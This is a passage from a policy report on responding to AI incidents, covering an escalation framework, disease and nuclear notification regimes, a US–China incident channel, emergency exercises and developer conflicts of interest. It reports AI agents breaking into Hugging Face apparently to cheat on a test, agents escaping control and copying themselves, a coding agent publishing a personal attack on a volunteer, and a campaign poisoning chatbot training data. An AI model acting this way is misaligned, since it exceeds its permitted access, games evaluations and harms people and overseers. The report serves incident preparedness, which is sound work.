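The framework was published three months before the Hugging Face attack. Suppose an assessor had applied it on July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.

AI was clearly a cause, and no field is out of scope, so the case would have reached the immediate triggers. One of these applies when the developer has no confirmed ability to stop its system. Nobody outside OpenAI knew who the developer was, so nobody else could have confirmed that it had this ability. Under a strict reading, the trigger required escalation that day.

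Gomez and colleagues interpreted it more loosely in one of their test cases, in which a coding agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, but the researchers still assumed that the developer could intervene.

An assessor who followed that example would have gone on to the later criteria. The assessor would probably have known of no related incident, since Anthropic did not disclose its breaches until July 30. Stolen credentials would probably have rated level 2 or 3, as an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens did in the test. Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and nobody had confirmed harm abroad or permanent damage. The near-miss criterion would still have led to an alert, because agents with access to a platform that distributes models worldwide could have done far more damage,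 and other developers' agents might have done the same.

The result therefore depends on how one reads "confirmed". The strict reading would have been right in July, because OpenAI's agents were still running. But many agents on the internet are anonymous, and governments would quickly lose patience if several had to mobilise for each one. A sensible rule would be to escalate when an unidentified agent has broken into a system and nobody can show that it has stopped. Even an alert asking developers to check their records would have been useful, because Anthropic might then have started its search a week earlier.

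### Mistakes in the ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented cases and variations of them. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Several of these results are doubtful.

The most severe case, which ended in no action, concerned Lavender and The Gospel, systems that Israeli forces reportedly used to select targets in Gaza. The allegations include mass civilian casualties, and the Israeli military disputes this account. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case because it was military, although their scope criterion does not exclude any field. They suggest referring such cases to defence channels, which would at least leave a record.

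An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was also discarded because nobody had established that the suspect used AI. However, under the first criterion, an unclear case should stay open while officials investigate. A single chat log showing expert help with the poison would have moved the case straight to escalation.

The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm and abuse. Users of the chatbot Grok made up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. In the discussion of the results, both cases are at level 3, below the threshold, and escalated only because the harm crossed borders. The appendix lists the ChatGPT case at level 4. Officials in two countries working overnight would probably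 disagree too, since the people who designed the test gave the same case two different scores.

The ChatGPT case also shows a problem with using spread to trigger escalation when the harm is ongoing. A chatbot with users worldwide always meets the criterion, so the case would stay escalated forever and officials would start to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and escalating when it rises sharply, as banks do with fraud.

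Evidence was hard to get in almost every case, usually because developers held it. In a campaign linked to Russian military intelligence, a network of more than 280 websites published propaganda for AI systems to absorb during training. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 per cent of the time. Even developers would not have had enough evidence to identify the campaign, which journalists, auditors and intelligence agencies pieced together. An international system that relied only on developers' reports would have missed it.

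### China's emergency planning

Chinese authorities are extending the country's four emergency phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to AI. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has used the phases in its AI work. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper, compares the phases with developers' safety policies. It points out that China still lacked concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning, and suggests building these mechanisms on frontier safety policies.

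Western developers already have policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a Chinese developer adopted one, it could also help other countries, because their officials could recognise the thresholds. Chinese officials would still need to know whom to call in Washington when an agent has escaped.

Countries could also misunderstand each other's severity ratings. China grades natural disasters, accidents and health emergencies from level I, the most serious, to level IV, whereas level 1 is the mildest on the international nuclear scale. If China used its own numbering for AI incidents and another country followed the nuclear scale, a Chinese official who reported a "level 1 incident" could mean a catastrophe and be understood to mean a minor fault.

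*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a more recent publication from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for joint incident response so that what one country or platform learns can protect the others. It proposes dividing the response according to who actually controls the model, its permissions and its applications. It also proposes preparing options for human takeover, reduced service, rollback and shutdown before a dangerous model is deployed. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, with contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei and from organisations abroad.

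The conference also assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. There were also wide gaps in emergency response, improvement after incidents, and cross-border exchanges and exercises. Governments may have arrangements they do not publish, but a foreign official who needs help urgently would have difficulty using them. The study excludes military AI, where a misunderstanding between states could be most dangerous.

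### The US–China incident channel

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described talks held a few days earlier as candid, in-depth and constructive.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. Both announce the communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". The leaders differed more in tone. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for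 AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always remain under human control.

Neither statement defines an incident. Two specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly entered a Chinese health portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff notifying each other of break-ins and ministers calling one another when people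 are at risk.

Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its developers report serious incidents. Without one, the official who answers the call may know less about the incident than the victim does. He thinks the channel could still be useful when relations are tense, but in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Routine technical contact might be easier to maintain because responding would carry less political meaning.

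Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

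The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. On November 20, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* added that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither report mentions a session of the formal dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. The leaders' conversation loosely met the November deadline, but there was still no public confirmation that an American official could send an alert and a Chinese official would receive it.

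### Disease outbreaks

Countries already have a duty to warn one another about diseases. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, a government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event qualifies. Some diseases always qualify, including smallpox and SARS. For most others, officials ask four questions:

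- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO of a health event if the answer to at least two of four screening questions is yes. Officials do not need to know the cause, which makes this a useful model for AI incidents that may take weeks to explain. Every country also has a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour.

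The system worked quickly in April 2009. The United States notified WHO of a new strain of influenza within days of confirming its first cases, and WHO declared an international emergency a week later.

China's delay in reporting SARS was one reason for the revision. China told WHO about the outbreak in February 2003, about three months after the first cases. The old regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require a report. The new ones did not prevent another delay. On December 31, 2019, WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on January 3, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours.

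Still, the regulations let WHO use unofficial sources and request confirmation without waiting for an official notification. An AI agreement should include the same power, because a victim, a journalist or a cloud company may report an incident before the developer's government does.

### Nuclear accidents

The international system for reporting nuclear accidents began after the Soviet government failed to promptly disclose the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The government announced the accident two days later, on the evening after radiation set off an alarm at a Swedish power station. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to give immediate notice, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of an accident that could release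 significant radiation across a border. The notice must cover the time, place and nature of the accident, and the country must then supply information on the release and the weather so that its neighbours can prepare.

The International Nuclear Event Scale, introduced in 1990, is separate from the convention. It helps people understand an event but does not determine whether a government must report it. The scale runs from level 1 to level 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. The country concerned normally rates its own accident, and its first rating can be far too low. Japan promptly notified the agency of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but initially rated it level 4 and took a month to raise the rating to level 7.

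The convention has not made countries acknowledge every release either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no country has admitted responsibility. The amounts posed little danger in Europe, so the duty to notify may not have applied. Even without an admission, other governments knew that there had been a release and roughly where.

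### Hazards that outsiders cannot measure

Other countries can seldom check independently whether an AI incident has happened. Radiation drifts over borders, and a foreign hospital can test a sick traveller, but a neighbouring country can't measure any trace of stolen weights or of an agent that escapes its limits inside a developer's own network. When an agent enters a foreign system, the victim may find signs of it but not know who sent it. Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI took nine days, even though both companies were investigating.

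A severity scale modelled on the nuclear one would be hard to enforce. Scientists abroad can estimate how much radiation a reactor has released, but the developer may be the only one who knows whether it has shut down every copy of an agent. Governments could make this easier to verify by requiring cloud companies to keep records and by giving evaluators from another country access after a serious incident. Both would be difficult between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other of collecting secrets.

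Governments could adopt other features that depend much less on outside measurement: a short list of events that always require notice, a 24-hour deadline, contact points staffed at night, and the right to ask about unofficial reports. The Future Society recommends that the international network of government AI institutes develop common protocols for sharing information and containing incidents. These institutes are a sensible first point of contact, but most cannot order a company to act, so each would need a direct line to an official who can.

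Honest countries also need to know that reporting an incident will not automatically hurt them. In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported a new variant of the coronavirus, and other governments banned flights from the region within days. An AI agreement could promise that a country which notifies the others within 24 hours will face only the restrictions needed to contain the incident, and that these restrictions will expire unless there is evidence that they are still needed.

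## Do plans and exercises improve the response?

Severity scales, filed plans and night phone lines all rest on the assumption that people who plan and rehearse respond better in a real emergency. Nobody can test this properly on frontier AI yet, because there have been few incidents and hardly any plans. Airports, flood planners and health services have a longer but mixed record. Rehearsals seem to help when somebody acts on what they reveal.

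### Sioux City, 1989

On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the controls. The crew steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines for about 45 minutes and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

Haynes (1991), the captain, described how the city had prepared. In a live drill in 1987, rescuers practised for the crash of a wide-body airliner on the airport's closed runway, with 150 survivors. No aircraft of that type served Sioux City. Gary Brown, the director of emergency services, was not satisfied with the result, so he brought more services into the plan and arranged for surrounding communities to help. Their representatives joined the planning meetings, and the organisers kept rehearsing and updating the plan.

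The real crash closely matched the drill. The aircraft came down on a closed runway, as in the drill, about 35 minutes after the control tower raised the alarm. Because the pilots doubted they would reach the airport, dispatchers asked towns along the route to send vehicles out to the highways. Thirty-four ambulances came from more than 28 agencies, some of them 60 miles away, and within about an hour and a half all the victims were in hospital or on their way there. The Los Angeles Times' *Sioux City Crash Survivors Return to Face Their Fears* credited the drilled rescuers with saving dozens of people who might have died if care had come later.

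That estimate is plausible, but nobody knows how a city that hadn't drilled would have done with the same luck. Haynes lists luck first among the reasons people survived. Hospitals were changing shifts, so they had double the usual staff, and 285 members of the Air National Guard were on duty at the airport, the only day that month they were there. The weather was clear. Responders also had 35 minutes' notice, and few AI incidents will come with that much warning.

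Part of the response also failed. The first two fire engines ran out of water, and the truck that should have refilled them could not pump because a loose part had blocked its hose. Firefighters needed about two hours to control the fire. Thirty-five people died of smoke inhalation, though it is unclear whether a working truck could have reached any of them in time. A drill that required the truck to pump at full flow might have exposed the weak hose, but one that only required parking it in the right place would not have.

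### Hurricane Pam, 2004

In July 2004, FEMA brought about 300 federal, state and local officials to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an exercise based on a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm pushed water over the levees, flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Over several days, the officials drafted plans for search and rescue, shelter, medical care and other tasks. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

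Some of this preparation was useful. Rescuers used the approach they had worked out for Pam, in which boats carried stranded people to the nearest high ground and went back for more. Buses were then supposed to take those people out of the city, but planners had not settled who would supply the buses or drive them. A lack of money had delayed follow-up workshops, and the plan was still a draft. Senate investigators found that Louisiana's transport department had done nothing to prepare for its evacuation role under the state's new emergency plan. Buses began to evacuate the Superdome, the stadium where many thousands of people had taken refuge, about three days after the storm.

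A U.S. House committee concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly applied the lessons of the Hurricane Pam exercise. The exercise overestimated deaths many times over, but it correctly predicted the flood and the need for transport. Pam is therefore weak evidence against exercises. Officials knew what they lacked and had a year to get it, but the people who identified the need did not control the money or the vehicles.

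### Exercise Cygnus, 2016

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local authorities spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons.

Officials acted on some of them, for example by drafting emergency legislation that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But much of the other work stopped while civil servants prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. According to the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, the government had completed only eight of the 22 by June 2020. The public could not press for the rest because the government did not publish the exercise report until October 2020.

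Completing all 22 would still have left a large gap in Britain's preparations. Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imagined pandemic, with the virus already widespread, so nobody had to decide whether to stop it from spreading. In the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had to make that decision and also manage mass testing, contact tracing and lockdowns. The Inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had held a smaller exercise on a coronavirus, called Alice, in February 2016. Its participants raised quarantine and contact tracing, but little action followed.

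Where a scenario starts therefore matters as much as its subject. An AI exercise that opens with "your agent has broken into a hospital" skips the hours that OpenAI's staff handled worst in 2026, when they had seen an odd alarm but did not yet know of a victim.

In Sioux City, the man who disliked the drill could change the plan himself and persuade a few neighbours to join. Pam and Cygnus produced lists for large governments, where each item needed a budget and competed with other work. This difference fits the three outcomes better than the quality of the exercises does, since Cygnus was far larger and more elaborate than the drill in Iowa. But three cases can't prove that it decided the outcomes, and writers on disasters remember these cases partly because they make good lessons.

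### Plans written to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke goes further in *Mission Improbable* (1999), arguing that some plans are "fantasy documents", which organisations write to convince regulators, the public and themselves that they can control a danger they do not understand. Organisations tend to write such plans when they have little experience of the danger but must show that they are ready in order to keep operating. The planners may be sincere. They often compare the unknown danger to a familiar one, as American officials did when they modelled evacuation plans for nuclear war on evacuations for floods and hurricanes.

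One of Clarke's cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The oil companies had plans for cleaning up a very large spill, although nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from such a spill in open water. The barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service when the ship struck the reef, and it took more than twice the promised five hours to arrive. Crews recovered a small fraction of the oil.

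The plan was useless, and it was also harmful because it helped make oil shipping look safe. A developer could similarly use an impressive response plan to justify a training run it would otherwise have to delay.

Clarke's cases suggest several signs that a plan is there to reassure:

- It promises a result that nobody has achieved at that scale.
- It treats the disaster as a bigger version of something routine, without explaining why the routine methods would still work.
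- It relies on people who have not agreed to take part, or on equipment that nobody has counted.
- Its details belong to another place, like the walruses in the response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that was in force during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.
- Staff with a job in the plan cannot describe that job when asked.
- Drills have never led anyone to change it.

A promise to shut down every copy of a model shows the first and third signs if the developer has no complete list of copies, as with OpenAI in July 2026.

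Clarke accepts that plans based on experience can be realistic. A developer could practice stopping a misbehaving test every week and learn how long it takes, so its plan for a minor incident could be based on experience. But nobody has recovered stolen weights from a hostile government or removed a self-copying agent from thousands of computers. A single document can therefore be reliable for levels 1 and 2 of a severity scale and largely guesswork for level 4. It would be more honest to mark which steps staff have carried out, which they have only discussed, and which nobody knows how to do.

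### What survives when the plan fails

Defenders of planning reply that its main benefit is teaching the people involved who can do what, which they still know when events make the plan irrelevant. On September 11, 2001, New York City lost its emergency operations centre, next to the Twin Towers. Within days, officials had set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier, where they had been about to hold a bioterrorism drill. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the response, attributed much of this to the relationships and working habits that officials already had.

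Flight 232 is an even better example because the pilots had no plan. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator all considered a total loss of hydraulic power too unlikely to need a procedure. Investigators later gave other DC-10 pilots the same failure in a simulator and concluded that crews could not be trained to land the aircraft safely. Haynes credits a programme that United had started in 1980, which taught captains to draw on the knowledge of everyone else in the cockpit. In one training session, he had played a copilot who had to stop an overbearing captain from taking off into a thunderstorm. During the emergency, he got help with the throttles from an instructor pilot who was travelling as a passenger.

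This reply is persuasive for people who keep working together, but weaker for an AI developer whose staff change jobs every year or two, or for a company that has its lawyers write the plan and tells its engineers to read it. It also makes planning hard to criticise, since anyone can claim after a bad response that the contacts were valuable. Organisers could test the claim six months after an exercise by asking participants whom they would call at night and having them make the call.

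### The nuclear model

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, officials spent days unsure whether to evacuate the area. At the time, American plants could operate without approved emergency plans for the surrounding communities. In 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made such plans a condition of an operating licence. It can license a reactor only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency.

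Emergency plans for a US nuclear power plant cover evacuation and sheltering within about ten miles, and protecting food and water within about fifty. The operator must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The operator and these authorities carry out a full exercise about every two years. NRC inspectors assess the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluators assess the authorities.

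If the evaluators find a serious weakness outside the plant, the authorities normally have about four months to correct it and show that they have. If the NRC finds that preparedness no longer provides reasonable assurance, and nobody corrects the problem within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down. There was no such deadline for acting on the lessons of Cygnus.

The licence condition also gave companies a strong reason to write fantasy documents, and Clarke counts the Shoreham plant on Long Island among his examples. The county decided that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part. The power company then wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic. After years of dispute, the company agreed to close the finished plant, which had never gone into commercial service. An AI developer should ask its cloud providers whether they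 will cooperate before it writes a plan that depends on them.

Outside grading has limits too. In a 2003 review for New York State, former FEMA director James Lee Witt found that the emergency plans for the Indian Point nuclear plant, near New York City, were designed more to comply with regulations than to protect people from radiation. The local authorities had been passing their exercises, but they knew each date in advance, and evaluators checked whether they had carried out the planned steps, not whether the steps would have worked in a real evacuation.

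No American reactor accident since 1979 has required a mass evacuation, so nobody knows how well drill grades predict performance in a real one. Japan also held regular nuclear drills before the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the local emergency centre, about five kilometres from the plant, was not adequately protected against radiation, and officials had to abandon it within days.

An AI version could be harder to game and cheaper, since testing whether a developer can stop an agent doesn't require closing a road. An outside evaluator could trigger a decoy alarm on an unannounced night and time how long staff take to isolate the test, find the other copies of the model and reach a person at the cloud provider. False alarms distract on-call engineers, and developers might object to them for that reason, but a few unannounced tests a year would be a small burden for a company that trains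 frontier models.

### What the research measures

Health services have studied emergency exercises more than most other fields have. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of training hospital staff to handle mass casualties, most of them about drills. The drills were good at revealing problems with command, communication and the movement of patients. But the studies had weak designs and used such different measures that the reviewers could not say which kind of training worked best.

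Williams, Nocera and Casteel (2008) found nine studies of disaster training for health workers that met their criteria. Most tested what participants knew, or how capable they felt, before and after the training. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether the training improved knowledge and skills or helped patients. A broader review of health emergency exercises by Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found that participants commonly reported more knowledge and confidence. It found much less evidence about whether these gains last or improve a real response.

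Researchers measure confidence largely because they can easily hand out a questionnaire before people leave the room. A real disaster may not come for twenty years, and by then many of the participants will have moved on. The organisers who run the evaluation also usually want to show that the exercise was worth the money. Confidence can be misleading, because a smooth exercise with an easy scenario may leave people surer of a plan that would fail. Research on debriefs is stronger, mainly because teams in those studies repeat a task and researchers can compare the results.

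Even a real benefit would be hard to detect in incident outcomes. Suppose rehearsed teams contain 70 per cent of incidents in time and unrehearsed teams contain 50 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 90 incidents in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference. In 2026, four developers disclosed a total of about 30 incidents, few of which involved a team that had rehearsed anything similar.

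So the lack of proof that exercises save lives is weak evidence against them. Without that proof, though, positive questionnaires from participants shouldn't count as evidence of readiness. Developers could test exercises better than hospitals can, because they can create a realistic alarm whenever they like. They could randomly assign half of their on-call teams to a monthly drill and compare how many minutes each group takes to stop a simulated escape. This would measure the teams' performance, which questionnaires don't, but it would not show how either group would handle a real agent that resists.

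### CISA's four-hour exercise

The US government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024, at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. They worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate. OpenAI took part, but CISA did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta among the participants.

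Clayton Romans, a CISA official quoted by CyberScoop, said the exercise was partly meant to establish a common vocabulary and introduce newer AI companies to firms that CISA had worked with for years. Four hours was enough for that, but it left fewer than five minutes for each participant to speak, so the exercise could not have shown whether any of them could carry out what they described. The exercise produced the collaboration playbook of January 2025, but CISA has published no scores or response times that outsiders could compare with a later exercise.

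OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that it did not make a habit of using the contacts. Its head of security had praised the exercise two years earlier, but OpenAI mentions no government agency in its account of its first response to the Hugging Face attack. It may have called CISA without saying so. The 2024 scenario also seems to have been closer to an ordinary security incident than to an attack by the company's own agents, so staff may not have thought to call CISA.

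### RAND's crisis games

RAND has run a much larger series of games, in which players act as senior officials during an imaginary AI crisis. Girven, who works on the project, wrote that the team had run 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) covers 26 games from the series, played between April 2025 and May 2026. These 26 games concern economic and social crises caused by artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do most human intellectual work.

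Each game usually has 10 to 16 players and lasts two hours. A facilitator presents a crisis, the players discuss what to do, and then the situation changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record the discussion on a standard template. For this report, an internal AI tool summarised the notes and researchers checked the result.

In nearly every game, players feared that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also worried about falling income tax revenue and about AI companies powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends that legislators authorise emergency spending in advance, to take effect when job losses cross a threshold. It also recommends playbooks for dominant AI companies, with steps ranging from requests for information to emergency intervention. These proposals again rely on triggers and roles, this time applied to unemployment.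 But none of the 26 games tested whether anyone could contain an escaped agent.

An earlier report in the series, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of a scenario that opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

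The players wanted to deter further aggression, for example around Taiwan, if China was behind the attack, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if the agents were acting alone. Preparing for one case would have undermined the response to the other. The players therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening infrastructure defences.

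Players also realized they did not know which systems to unplug, whether the government could unplug them, or what else would stop working. In one run, players pointed out the agents might already control the phone network, so officials would need another way to communicate. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others thought this could wreck equipment that responders needed. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, months before the two governments announced one.

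The players wanted a detailed response plan made before the crisis. This is useful for knowing what experienced people feel they lack, but it does not show that a plan would have helped, because no group had one. Smith and colleagues proposed running the scenario again with ready-made playbooks or better tools for tracing an attack. If groups with a playbook agreed sooner on actions that experts later judged sound, that would be evidence that playbooks help, though from an exercise rather than a real crisis.

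The mix of players also limits what the games show about how an actual cabinet would behave. Only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs went to current or former US officials, and junior analysts filled nine of the 12 places in one run. This mix suited RAND's aim of gathering a wide range of ideas. The designers chose to make rogue agents the culprit, so the games can't show how likely such an attack is.

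*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had funded a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

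Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they depended on what the developer told them. In the second turn, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model, and the officials lost most of their leverage over FlowGPT. These findings match the weaknesses that RAND's researchers and others had identified on paper. They carry more weight because the officials who struggled held the rank of those who would have to make the decisions.

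### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" on terrorism that uses AI. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work backwards to explain it. The method can counter wishful thinking, since participants don't have to argue that the failure is possible.

Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, explained the project in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The researchers counted an attack as major if it killed or seriously hurt more than 50 people or caused more than a billion dollars in damage, similar to thresholds in some AI laws. They expect the most likely source of such an attack to be either a model with published weights or a poorly protected model on a developer's own servers. Casper said that open models trail closed ones by about six months,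 and that removing a model's safeguards by retraining it costs at most a few thousand dollars. A search of Hugging Face could turn up about 15,000 models that users had already altered in this way.

The six-month gap is the most useful part of this for response planning. If it holds, hospitals, banks and software makers have roughly six months after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model to prepare for an open model with the same ability, which the developer of the closed model can't shut off. Casper expected an open model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 by about Christmas. He was much less certain about biological and chemical attacks, for which there is less public research and no major incident to learn from.

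A pre-mortem involves no responders, so it cannot reveal that a phone number is wrong or that two agencies both expect to be in charge. It is also limited by what its writers can imagine. This team started from deliberate terrorism and would have had little reason to think of agents breaking into a company to cheat on a test. Casper said the team also wanted to speed up an informed discussion after a first attack, so that governments could prevent a second. The paper could do this even if its scenarios are wrong in detail, as long as officials read it before they need it.

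## What if the responders come from the industry that caused the failure?

In the European exercises, officials could judge the model only by asking the company that built it. A real government would be in much the same position. After a control incident, the developer usually holds the logs and the model, employs the people who understand them, and can stop the agents faster than anyone else. It also has the most to lose, because lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation may follow. Officials who exclude the developer leave the work to people who don't know the system, but if they leave it in charge, everyone else has to rely on the facts it supplies.

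The developer and the public often want the same thing. For example, a company whose agents are loose in somebody else's network has strong reasons to stop them. The developer's interests diverge from the public's over a few decisions, and a response plan can treat those decisions differently.

### Five decisions that interest can bend

A conflict of interest can do damage even when nobody lies, because a tired team may stop looking for other explanations once it finds a comforting one.

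- **Declaring an incident.** If staff call an event a near miss or a bug, they avoid awkward calls to victims and officials. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though the company said it was working on one. Without a written rule, the people who decide whether to disclose an incident also know what disclosure will cost.
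- **Estimating harm.** Lawsuits and fines tend to grow with the number of victims, so a developer benefits from a low count. It also benefits if the model's behaviour sounds excusable. Anthropic's first explanation of its test breaches was the more flattering one, and the company withdrew it six weeks later.
- **Choosing what to preserve.** Investigators can't miss a file they have never heard of. Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, agreed to plead guilty to destroying evidence. The fine was $200,000, the legal maximum, according to *Halliburton admits to destroying evidence in wake of Gulf oil spill*.
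- **Selecting reviewers.** The developer can choose someone friendly, or choose someone independent and limit the questions. OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could examine.
- **Deciding when to restart.** Every week of a pause gives rivals time to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI leaders that the industry may need to slow down but that no single company can afford to do so alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to resume the work they had paused.

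### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico set off explosions on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the seabed until July 15.

The federal regulator had approved BP's response plan. On paper, BP's contractors could collect nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, but crews skimmed only roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, about 3 per cent of the oil. The plan also listed a wildlife expert who had died four years before BP filed it. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, concluded in the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) that BP had not adequately anticipated a blowout a mile below the surface and at first lacked the means to deal with one. He added that the government had underestimated the risk too. The same response system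 had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year, according to a separate review summarised in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, but years of success with small spills had not prepared anyone for this one.

After an oil spill, American law requires the polluter to pay for the cleanup and take part in it. A federal official directs the work, and at sea that official is a Coast Guard officer. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from 2010, gives two reasons for involving the company: it knows its own equipment, and having it pay at once is more efficient than suing it later. During the BP spill, it was hard to tell who was in charge. One command post was in BP's offices in Houston. At another, most Coast Guard officers had a BP counterpart, and on some teams a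 Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee.

BP had the most control at the well. It operated the remote-controlled submersibles and directed the ships overhead, so scientists needed its cooperation to get pictures or samples. BP had a safety reason for controlling access, because a ship that drifted a few feet could ruin an operation. The Coast Guard knew how to remove oil from the surface but could contribute little to closing a well 5,000 feet down. Officials searched the rest of the government, including the military, for experts on blowouts, found almost none, and eventually turned to other oil companies. Some Coast Guard responders said afterwards that they had been more like observers during BP's first attempts to stop the leak.

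### How much oil was leaking?

The company with the best view of the leak also had the strongest reason to underestimate its size. The table shows estimates of the flow during the first two months.

| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 |
| April 27 | John Amos of the group SkyTruth, from satellite images | 5,000–20,000 |
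| April 28 | Coast Guard, using a federal scientist's figure | 5,000 |
| May 1 | Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer, from a Coast Guard map | 26,500 |
| May 13 | Three academics, from BP's video | 10,000–50,000 |
| May 27 | The government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–25,000 |
| June 10 | The same group | 20,000–40,000 |
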